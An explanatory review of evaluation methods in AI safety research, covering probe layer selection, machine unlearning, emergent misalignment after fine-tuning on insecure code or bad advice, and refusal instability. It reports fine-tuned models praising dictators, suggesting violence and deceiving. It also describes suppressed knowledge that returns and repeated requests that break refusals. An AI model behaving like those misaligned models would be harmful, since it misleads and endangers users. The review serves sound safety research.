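A layer chosen for its high test score will probably do less well on new data, as will the best of many hyperparameter settings chosen the same way. Dong and colleagues say they chose their layers by test score. They trained probes on eight combinations of attack, agent instructions and working environment, then tested every layer on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The best layer in each of their eight models scored between 0.934 and 0.979. They describe these scores as the strongest signal in each model, not as the performance of a method for choosing layers, and advise developers to choose the layer on separate calibration data.

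Some layers really are better than others, so the gap between the best and the average layer does not measure how much choosing the best one inflates the score. Only new test data would show how much of the best layer's lead was luck. Each model's test set has more than 22,000 examples, which limits the role of chance, but the examples come from only 16 combinations and resemble one another. The score also depends on the number of training passes. For Kimi-K3, the largest model, the AUROC was 0.974 after one pass and 0.953 after ten. The paper's headline figure for this model is 0.977, while an appendix gives 0.960 for the standard five passes.

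The instruction pair that Natarajan and colleagues chose on validation data improved the average AUROC by 0.032. Choosing the best of 16 specialized pairs separately for each dataset, using the test results, improved it by 0.108. Part of this larger gain must be luck. One of the datasets has only 54 examples, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07. If 16 equally good probes had independent errors, the best would appear to beat the average by about 0.12 on that dataset. The real probes make similar errors, which reduces the effect.

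To check how much of the gain was real, they split each dataset in half at random ten times and chose the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Some pairs therefore suit certain kinds of deception better, but a developer who knows only the kind of deception may still choose a poor pair. On artificial datasets, each containing one known kind, the probe meant for that kind beat the default in 12 of 16 cases but was among the three best in only eight.

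Researchers can make the same mistake with seeds. Picking the seed that did best on the test data would have roughly halved the reported loss of Google's attention probe without improving the monitor.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* avoids the problem by choosing layers through cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training data and tests on the rest. It scores the chosen layer on held-out data only after making this choice. It keeps related examples in the same part of the split so that a probe cannot do well by recognizing near-copies. The code numbers these groups in sorted order because Python's built-in hash function can give different values in each session, which would change the split.

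## Unlearning: learning rates, starting models and changed rankings

A probe can flag a dangerous answer, but it leaves the underlying knowledge in the model. Unlearning is meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, such as private data or hazardous biology. Developers put the data they want to remove in a forget set and data whose effects they want to keep in a retain set.

### The goal and three kinds of method

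The ideal result is a model that behaves as if developers had retrained it without the forget set. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, measure the distance from that ideal over a set of test inputs:

d = average of ‖unlearned model's prediction − retrained model's prediction‖²

Retraining a large model usually costs too much, so most studies use two substitute scores. Forgetting measures how badly the model answers questions about the forget set, and retention measures how well it answers other questions. The two scores conflict, because a model that outputs only nonsense does well on forgetting but badly on retention.

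Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set, which makes the original answers less and less likely. The objective has no natural stopping point, so the learning rate and the number of steps determine how much other knowledge the model loses.

KL Min combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a KL penalty that keeps the model's outputs on the retain set close to the original model's. Its main settings are the learning rate and the penalty's strength.

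RMU targets activations instead of outputs. At one layer, it pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a random vector and keeps those for retain-set text near their original values. Besides the learning rate, researchers must choose the layer, the relative weight of the two aims and a steering coefficient, which sets the length of the random vector.

### A learning rate that reverses the winner

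*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared RMU and KL Min on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text. Each method's score was the model's average on retain-set questions minus its average on forget-set questions, using questions held out from training. When both methods used a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU scored clearly higher and KL Min seemed to have no effect. At 0.00005, KL Min scored much higher than RMU.

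A benchmark with one shared learning rate could therefore have supported either conclusion. Chew and colleagues list eight earlier benchmarks for unlearning in multimodal models. Five used the same settings for every method, two chose settings separately for each method, and one did not list its settings.

They tuned nine methods separately on two models for their own benchmark. The forget and retain sets covered 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. The table shows retention minus forget-set performance in points, calculated from the published averages.

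| Method | How it forgets | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GADiff | Gradient ascent on the forget set, ordinary training on the retain set | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| IDK | Trains the model to say that it doesn't know | 34.4 | 31.4 |
| KL Min | Gradient ascent with a KL penalty on the retain set | 34.0 | 0.6 |
| SCRUB | Moves away from the original outputs on the forget set and stays near them on the retain set | 31.1 | 59.0 |
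| RMU | Pushes activations towards a random vector | 17.9 | 31.3 |
| MANU | Removes neurons that matter mostly for the forget set | 4.2 | 21.6 |
| LLMU | Gradient ascent, training on unrelated answers and a KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| GA | Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| NPO | Gradient ascent that weakens as forgetting proceeds | −0.1 | −1.2 |

KL Min still beats RMU on one model and loses to it on the other. It made Qwen forget almost nothing, possibly because the learning rates tried didn't go high enough. The highest rate tried for KL Min was 0.00005 on LLaVA and 0.00002 on Qwen, and the search picked the highest value both times. On each model, six of the eight methods with a learning rate did best at one end of the range tried, nearly always the top. Widening the ranges, as Ahrabian's team did for DPO, would have reduced this problem.

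The study used a single seed, so the difference of less than 0.1 points between IDK and RMU on Qwen doesn't show which method is better. GADiff's lead of more than 26 points on LLaVA is harder to attribute to chance, but the study doesn't estimate the spread between runs.

### Why repeating the unlearning step is not enough

Researchers often repeat the unlearning step with several seeds but start from the same trained model each time. In *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) separate the training seed, which produces the starting model, from the unlearning seed. They trained a small image classifier with 75 training seeds and applied each unlearning method to every resulting model with ten unlearning seeds. They did this for 15 combinations of dataset and class to forget.

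With I starting models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average score is:

(training variance + unlearning variance ÷ J) ÷ I

Increasing J shrinks only the second term, just as adding test questions cannot remove the effect of a training seed. For the unlearning method UNSIR, accuracy on a forgotten class had an average variance of 38.6 from training and 22.9 from unlearning. With these values, the formula gives the following standard errors.

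| Starting models | Unlearning runs per model | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.0 |

A researcher who ran unlearning ten times on one starting model would also underestimate the uncertainty. The standard error estimated from the spread of those runs would be about 1.5 points, but the real figure is 6.4. If the method has no random steps, repeated runs on one model give identical results, so the estimated standard error would be zero.

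Unlearning seeds are still useful, because unlearning usually takes much less time than training. To get the most precision from a fixed budget, Lanyon and colleagues recommend this number of unlearning runs per starting model, rounded up:

√((unlearning variance ÷ training variance) × (training cost ÷ unlearning cost))

If the training and unlearning variances are equal and training takes nine times as much compute as unlearning, the best number of unlearning runs per starting model is three. A 95% confidence interval of plus or minus one point on forget accuracy required an average of 12 starting models for a method called Bad Teacher and 184 for UNSIR. In some cases the unlearning seed mattered more than the training seed. When a method called Random Labels removed part of a class, the unlearning variance was about six times the training variance.

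Lanyon and colleagues also found a mistake in the reference code for SSD, a method that shrinks the weights most important to the forget set. SSD is meant to measure importance by squaring each example's gradient and then averaging, but the code averaged the gradients within each batch before squaring. For two examples with gradients of 3 and −3, the correct value is 9, but the code gives 0. Correcting the mistake removed SSD's dependence on the unlearning seed. But when SSD removed a whole class, the standard deviation of forget accuracy across training seeds rose from about 0.3 to 21 points. They had kept the settings chosen for the old code, so the corrected method might do better after retuning.

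In a smaller test, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with five training seeds on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors. Each fine-tuning run took about ten minutes, so repeating it is feasible even for language models. After one unlearning run per model, the results of some methods, including gradient ascent, covered nearly the full range of both scores.

That experiment cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of seed, because each starting model had only one unlearning run. The design of TOFU's forgetting score also explains some of its spread, but not the spread in retention. The score is the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, and if the two behaved alike, any p-value from 0 to 1 would be about equally likely.

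The retrained model also varies with its seed. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* that retraining can produce models with substantially different properties, so a single retrained model is not a sufficient reference.

### The order of earlier training

Two starting models can also differ because they were trained on the same data in different orders. Yu and colleagues studied this for methods that use only gradients from the forget set, such as gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term. Their results do not cover KL Min or RMU, which also use the retain set.

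In linear regression, two models trained on the same datasets in opposite orders provably move apart exponentially during gradient ascent. For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, the loss on the forget set is (θ − 1)², and the step size is 0.05. Each step of gradient ascent then multiplies the weight's distance from 1 by 1.1. If two models start with weights of 1.1 and 1.2, the gap between them grows from 0.1 to about 11.7 after 50 steps. The retrained model is a fixed target, so the two models cannot both end up close to it.

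To test this in language models, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's author profiles, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied only where the refusals came in the training order, and later used the refusals as the forget set. When they applied gradient ascent to Llama 3.1 8B, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 if the model had learned refusals first, but by 2.9 if it had learned them last.

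In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method, the forget set was hardest to remove straight after the model had learned it. The experiment had only one fine-tuned model for each training order and base model, so differences between orders include the effect of the seed. But with gradient ascent, for all five base models, the version that had learned refusals last was the slowest to forget. If the order made no difference, that would happen about once in 1,000 experiments.

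The side effects were less regular. For the two largest models, the change in accuracy on grade-school mathematics differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. No order was consistently the worst, so the seed may explain part of that difference.

The order of training can also affect how thoroughly a model forgets. Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on two phrasings of the same answers, in six different orders, and then unlearned one phrasing. The other phrasing also became unlikely in only two of the six cases. A developer therefore cannot assume a method will work equally well on a model with a different training history.

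### Two ways to tune

Scholten and colleagues tried 100 configurations of each method on TOFU. They averaged results over five seeds per configuration, except for the largest model, Gemma 3 12B, which they ran only once per configuration. Their own method, which trains a model on its own answers to the forget questions, gave the best trade-off between forgetting and retention.

Averaging over seeds makes it less likely that a configuration wins by luck. If all 100 configurations were equally good, the best of 100 single runs would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If each configuration were averaged over five runs, the best would be only about 1.1 single-run standard deviations above it. However, if all five runs start from the same fine-tuned model, their average doesn't account for variance from the seed used to train that model. As in the DPO comparisons, averages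 can also hide a collapsed run, and equal tuning budgets can favour methods with few hyperparameters.

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, used Bayesian search, which chooses each new configuration in light of earlier results. For TOFU, they ran 50 trials per method on a 1B Llama model, then tried five learning rates on an 8B model. For RWKU, a benchmark about real public figures, they ran 20 trials followed by five learning rates. A full evaluation with a language model as judge cost about $180, so a cheaper score guided the search. On TOFU, this was the difference in extraction strength between the retain set and the forget set:

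extraction strength = 1 − k/T

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and k is how many tokens from the start of the answer the model must be given before it completes the rest exactly. If it must be given the first four tokens of a ten-token answer, the extraction strength is 0.6. If it always gets the last token wrong, the extraction strength is 0, even though it produces almost the whole answer.

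The search selected settings using a score that takes little compute, and this score can hide large differences between methods. FUNDIAL and ATWU scored 0.712 and 0.717 on it, but 35.4 and 78.1 out of 100 on the judge's evaluation, which subtracts the loss on the retain set from the amount forgotten. The search may therefore have rejected FUNDIAL configurations that would have scored higher on the judge's evaluation.

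Thorough tuning still changed the ranking. RMU scored 85.9 on TOFU with the 8B model, ahead of several newer methods, which contradicts earlier papers. Its best learning rate was more than four times as high on the 8B model as on the 1B model, while the best rate for several other methods did not change. Reusing one model's learning rate on the other would have put RMU at a disadvantage.

ATWU, which Yüce and colleagues developed, came first with 91.7, but each final score comes from a single run. ATWU's selected settings on TOFU are all round numbers, unlike those of the other methods, so they may come from the developers' starting configuration. If so, ATWU had more tuning than the 50 trials.

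### Different code and different scores

The same method name can refer to different code. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) note in *OpenUnlearning* that NPO was formulated differently in the code for TOFU and for MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books. NPO results on the two benchmarks therefore described different methods. OpenUnlearning is a shared codebase for methods, benchmarks and scores.

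Dorna and colleagues used it to compare eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning trials each. Each method's overall score is the harmonic mean of its scores for forgetting, privacy and utility (retained ability). The privacy score is high when an attacker has as much trouble telling whether the forget set was in the training data as they would with a model retrained without that set. The table adds an ordinary average, calculated from the published scores.

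| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| SimNPO (NPO without a reference model) | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| AltPO (trains on alternative answers) | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 |

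GradDiff is last of the eight methods by the harmonic mean but second by the ordinary average. It combines the same two steps as GADiff, which was the best method on LLaVA in Chew's comparison. Chew's score keeps rising as forget-set performance falls, so a model can score higher by forgetting more than a retrained model would. GradDiff's forgetting score of 0.97 is far above the retrained model's 0.31, and unusually bad answers on the forget set can reveal which data someone tried to remove. The two studies also used different models and data, so the scoring may not explain the whole reversal.

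The choice of metric also matters within each category. Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics on 30 models that had learned the target facts and 30 that had not. Extraction strength separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.92. ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, reached only 0.79, partly because a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one. Scholten's team used a form of ROUGE for its comparison.

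Results on TOFU may also make unlearning look easier than it is. In Chew's experiments, facts that a model had learned through fine-tuning, as in TOFU, disappeared much faster than knowledge from pretraining.

### Suppressed knowledge can return

A model that scores low on the forget set may have lost the knowledge, or it may only have stopped showing it in that test. After RMU, the Qwen model in Chew's study answered only 2.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly when an image showed the forgotten concept, but 83.9% when the question named the concept in words. RMU had broken the link between the image and the facts without removing the facts.

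Suppressing an answer can even help identify it. Scholten and colleagues posed multiple-choice questions about the forget set to a model that had been unlearned with NPO. When the model assigned one option an extremely low probability, that option was often the correct one.

Dorna and colleagues used two stress tests to check whether low scores last. The first was quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision and adds no information. If the forget-set score rises afterwards, some of the knowledge must have survived unlearning. The second was relearning, in which the unlearned model and a retrained model both train on the forget set. For each metric, they calculated:

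relearning robustness = retrained model's gain ÷ unlearned model's gain, with a maximum of 1

If the retrained model gains 0.2 and the unlearned model gains 0.4, the result is 0.5, which suggests the unlearned model is recovering old knowledge instead of learning it from scratch. ROUGE scored 0.48 on this test and extraction strength scored 0.68 across about 400 unlearned models, before the team filtered out unrealistic cases. Four metrics based on detecting training data scored between 0.48 and 0.61 under quantization, so a model could pass them and then fail after routine compression.

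Showing that unlearning has made a model safe therefore requires tests with reworded questions, quantization and relearning, as well as a low forget-set score. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends this approach to multimodal models. It compares ten methods with consistent tuning, tests them against attacks on the model, its inputs and its outputs, and checks whether common metrics can distinguish removed knowledge from suppressed knowledge. The measured durability of safeguards in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, also varies with the seed and the training code.

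## Safety behaviour after fine-tuning: emergent misalignment and refusals

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplies insecure code without mentioning its flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised dictators and suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this kind of broad change after narrow training.

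The main control was the same fine-tuning on secure code. A second control kept the insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes this second control as the one that defines the phenomenon. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and did not arise with either control. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect.

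### Questions, thresholds and judges

A language model judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for both alignment with human values and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The best-known result, about 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because these had produced interesting behaviour. On their 48 preregistered questions, the rate was 6%.

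Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found the same pattern. The model trained on insecure code scored lower on alignment than the one trained on secure code, by an average of 11.7 points on the eight questions and 6.5 points on the 48. Even among the eight, the gap ranged from 2.1 points on a question about marital frustration to 32.1 points on one about the model's wish.

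The threshold for counting an answer as misaligned also affects the results. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, scored the same sets of answers under different rules. The table shows the share counted as misaligned under each rule.

| Training data | Judge | A score of exactly 30 counts | It does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal dataset | GPT-4o mini | 42.0% | 26.9% |
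| Unpopular aesthetic preferences | GPT-4o mini | 9.6% | 3.7% |
| Unpopular aesthetic preferences | GPT-5 mini | 12.9% | 8.0% |

The choice between "below 30" and "30 or below" matters so much because judges tend to give round scores. One remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. For example, if a judge assigns a 60% probability to 30 and 40% to 20, the weighted score is 26. With this method, the legal dataset's rate was 32.7% under either rule.

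After a model was trained on the harmless aesthetic preferences in the table, the weighted method counted 5.9% of its coherent answers as misaligned. Gupta and colleagues cite 4.0% for a model trained on misaligned code. A study that compares a fine-tuned model only with the original cannot show whether the harmful content caused the change.

Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons of rates between studies. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), raising the threshold from 50 to 90 changed the rates, but the difference between the models before and after fine-tuning kept the same pattern in all three tasks and all four models. These results are averages over three seeds.

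### Twelve open models with two seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on secure and on insecure code, normally with two seeds, and had it complete 240 sentences three times each. The sentences covered eight areas, including deception, power seeking and violence. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The measure of emergent misalignment was:

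difference = average score after secure code − average score after insecure code

This removes the decline in alignment that fine-tuning on any code might cause. A model counted as showing the effect if the difference was positive and statistically significant. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | First seed | Second seed | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
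| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | Inconsistent |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | No effect |

Only two of the 12 models showed the effect with both seeds, and three showed it with one. The number that never showed it is six in the paper's text but seven in its summary table. The difference is Llama-3.1-8B, which showed no effect with the first seed and has no result for the second in the full results. The other six showed no effect with either seed.

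The two Llama-3.1-70B runs show how fragile these categories are. If the first seed's p-value had been 0.049 instead of 0.051, the headline result would have been three consistent models instead of two. That p-value of 0.051 implies a standard error of about 0.5 points. If the second run's standard error is similar, the 1.07-point gap between the seeds is only about 1.5 times the gap's own standard error, so it may be due to chance. With 720 answers on a ten-point scale, the standard error of a run could not exceed about 0.26, so the test probably used far fewer answers, perhaps because the analysis excluded those that the judge had marked as code.

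The seed made a clearer difference to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the paper classifies as showing no effect. The two seeds gave results in opposite directions, and the difference between those results is about 2.8 times its standard error.

Two negative runs are too few to call a model immune. If insecure code caused the effect in half of a model's training runs, two runs would both be negative 25% of the time, and if it caused the effect in 30% of runs, both would be negative 49% of the time. The number of positive runs per model also does not show that the models differ in susceptibility. Across the 11 models with two results, 7 of 22 runs showed the effect. If every run had that same chance, about one model would show it twice, five once and five never, which is not far from the observed two, three and six. The size of the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1 is better evidence that some models are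 more susceptible than others.

A model that resists one dataset may still be vulnerable to another. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the same 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became significantly less aligned, including the six with two negative results for code. Some of that change is closer to what the models were trained on, because the test also asks about safety and harm. Seven of the 12 also got worse on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and is further from the medical data.

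The effect was consistent only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Across 13 models, including GPT-4o, larger models tended to show stronger effects (r = 0.67, p = 0.012), though Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the two models with the strongest effects may account for the correlation.

### When to stop training

Training on insecure code lasted about 40 steps, and Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints along the way. For each run that ended up misaligned, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the models trained on secure and insecure code did not differ significantly. They also measured how much of the coding task the model had learned by then. The table shows the two models with a consistent effect.

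| Model | Last safe step, first seed | Task learned | Last safe step, second seed | Task learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 | 93.3% | 8 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24 | 96.6% | 12 | 75.1% |

In the seven runs that developed emergent misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the task on average before the effect appeared, and at least 90% in five of them. The stopping point is therefore a hyperparameter that can determine whether a study finds the effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed almost no emergent misalignment after eight steps, but the strongest effect in the study after 40.

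The safe stopping point also depends on the seed, so each run needs its own checks during training. If a developer chose to stop at step 24 for Qwen3-235B after testing the first seed, the model trained with the second seed would already be misaligned by then.

"Safe" here means only that a test found no significant difference. A smaller test would detect fewer differences, so later checkpoints could count as safe. Schreiber and Goldstein also used the same 240 sentences to choose the checkpoints and to measure the effect, so new questions could reveal misalignment that those sentences did not.

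They also tested the models with system prompts designed to bring out misaligned behaviour. When a prompt told DeepSeek-V3.1 to be evil, 45% of its answers were misaligned after early stopping, compared with 36% after training on secure code and 74% after full training on insecure code. For Qwen3-235B, three hostile prompts produced misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time after early stopping, close to the 52% to 53% after full training and well above the 21% to 27% after secure code. Early stopping seems to have hidden Qwen's misalignment more than it prevented it, much as some unlearning methods suppress knowledge without removing it.

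Early stopping worked much less well for models fine-tuned on medical advice. On average, misalignment appeared after 39% of the reduction in training loss, and no model could reach 90% of the reduction without becoming misaligned.

The learning rate has a similar influence. Schreiber and Goldstein could not access intermediate checkpoints through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they instead trained GPT-4o with 3% of the default learning rate. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task, and the difference between training on secure and insecure code fell from 2.38 to 0.56 points.

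In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about avoiding the effect through training settings. In most of their combinations of model and dataset, misalignment rose steadily as the training loss fell. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with five learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned. The apparent advantages of some schedules shrank as they added test questions, and no schedule was meaningfully better.

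The two findings are compatible if the type of data matters. Writing insecure code has little to do with most questions about values, so a model may learn it before its other behaviour changes. Bad financial or medical advice harms the person asking, which makes the task harder to separate from broader misalignment. The two teams also measured learning differently. For code, Schreiber and Goldstein measured how insecure the model's programs were, which can level off while the loss keeps falling.

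### Length and format of the training data

In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round of risky advice misaligned the model, and about 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the effect. The model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, as if the safe examples had made it resistant.

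Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of training on risky advice could misalign the model again. Without this check, they could have reported a quick and lasting cure. They tested only one model family and size, so length may matter more or less in other models.

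*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity to format. Rewriting advice-seeking data as coding tasks, or coding tasks as requests for advice, significantly lowered the misalignment rate even though the content stayed the same. Differences in misalignment rates between datasets may therefore reflect their format as well as the harmful behaviour they teach.

### Evidence that the effect is real

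Despite this sensitivity, several teams have reproduced emergent misalignment with other data and models. Zhang and colleagues found it with insecure code and with several kinds of bad advice. They also found it with real answers about chemistry from Stack Exchange, so hidden signals in text written by another language model cannot be the only cause. Training on the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than training on the most upvoted ones, although both caused some.

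In Nadaf's experiments with Qwen2.5-14B over three seeds, 27.7% of answers were misaligned after narrow fine-tuning (95% confidence interval 21.3% to 34.6%). Nadaf then repeated the training while removing a small set of directions he had linked to a reckless persona from the model's activations. The rate fell to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the method is not yet a practical remedy.

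In the same model, however, Nadaf did not reproduce the original contrast between insecure code and insecure code with an educational purpose. The model gave misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases after training on insecure code, and in 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code with an educational purpose. At this model size, the evidence is therefore stronger for broad misalignment after bad advice than for the specific claim about insecure code.

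### Eight behaviours instead of one rate

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items and measures eight behaviours separately: toxic content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It excludes items from the subject area of the training data. For each behaviour, the shift is:

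shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If deceptive answers rise from 60% to 80%, the shift is 0.5, because the rate has moved half of the way to 100%. A rise from 0% to 20% is a shift of only 0.2. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, at 46% to 70% depending on the model, so its large shifts are partly due to this way of measuring them.

Across the 104 fine-tuned models, the misalignment rate on the original eight questions still tracked the average shift in behaviour reasonably well (rank correlation 0.84). But it often didn't show which behaviours had changed. After training on insecure code, the rate averaged 0.00, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18. When two fine-tuned models had the same rate, their largest difference on a single behaviour was typically 0.28.

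Domingues and colleagues compare the 0.28 with a measurement floor of 0.07, which they found by testing the same fine-tuned model on different samples of the items. They trained each combination with only one seed, so the floor does not include variation between seeds, which could account for some of the 0.28.

The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. This doesn't contradict Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation, since none of these models has more than 70 billion parameters. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect lower competence. Only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers use full attention, and the LoRA adapters changed attention weights only in those layers. The fine-tuning may therefore have influenced this model less than the others, which could explain its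 near-zero shift.

### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment mostly concerns harmful answers to harmless questions, and a model can develop it while still refusing harmful requests. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, GPT-4o refused 98.1% of harmful requests after training on insecure code and 99.0% after training on secure code. Other kinds of fine-tuning can weaken refusals much more.

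Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on the general instruction datasets Dolly and Alpaca, after removing all safety-related questions. They trained each combination with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

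Fine-tuning raised this score substantially for every combination of model and dataset, so the main finding does not depend on the choice of seed. The size of the increase is less certain. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on Dolly for four passes scored from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. This range seems to come from the tests at temperature 0.7, where outputs are partly random, so it combines training variance with decoding noise. Decoding noise alone would typically spread five such results over no more than about 0.05, which suggests that the training seed contributed.

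Fraser and colleagues also examined variation from training seeds and from sampling separately. With greedy decoding (temperature 0), scores still varied between training seeds. When they tested the same model five times at temperature 0.7, scores also varied, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the original ones.

The Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges over the five seeds overlapped considerably, so a researcher with one fine-tuned model might have found the opposite. The training data had a clearer effect. Over five seeds, Llama was much less harmful when trained on its own answers than when trained on human-written answers to the same questions. New content therefore seems to weaken refusals more than the process of fine-tuning does.

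### Refusals from one fixed model

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how much refusals vary without retraining, using seeds that control only how a finished model samples its answers. He gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the flip rate, which is the share of requests whose five answers did not all receive the same label.

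| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Average | 7.8% | 19.4% |

Rounding probably explains some of the flips at temperature 0, since all five of Qwen 2.5's answers were identical for only 154 requests (17.6%). Inconsistent labelling by the judge explains others, because it gave mixed labels to 9 of those 154. If it were equally inconsistent on the remaining requests, it would account for about 51 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels to only 1 of the 643 requests with identical answers.

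Larsen also calculated how often a single answer from Llama differs from the majority label for the same request. The rate was about 7.5% when he took the majority over all 20 answers from the four temperatures combined. When he took it over the five answers at a single temperature, the rate was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. Using three answers per request instead of one reduced the rate at temperature 1 to 5.2%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the majority includes the answers being tested.

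Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so a 7.5% error on individual requests shifts the overall refusal rate by less than 7.5 points. Refusals were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label) for 89% of copyright-related requests but for none of the requests about self-harm. A benchmark with many copyright questions would therefore look much noisier than one without them.

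Even an accurate average can understate the risk from a released model, because users can repeat a request. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, at least one of the 20 answers complied fully. For half of those combinations, the expected number of attempts before full compliance was two or fewer.

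## How many runs, how much tuning and which ablations a claim needs

A claim that a training method makes models safer needs repeated training runs, because repeated answers, like the 20 that Larsen collected for each request, only show how reliably one finished model behaves. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the claimed effect and on how much scores vary between seeds.

### The number of seeds per arm

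Suppose a researcher trains n runs in each of two arms, and scores within each arm have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two means then has a standard error of σ × √(2/n). A test at the usual 5% level counts the difference as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Power is the chance that the test detects a real difference of a given size, Δ. For 90% power, Δ must lie another 1.28 standard errors above the threshold, so Δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × σ × √(2/n). Solving for n gives:

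n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ ÷ Δ)²

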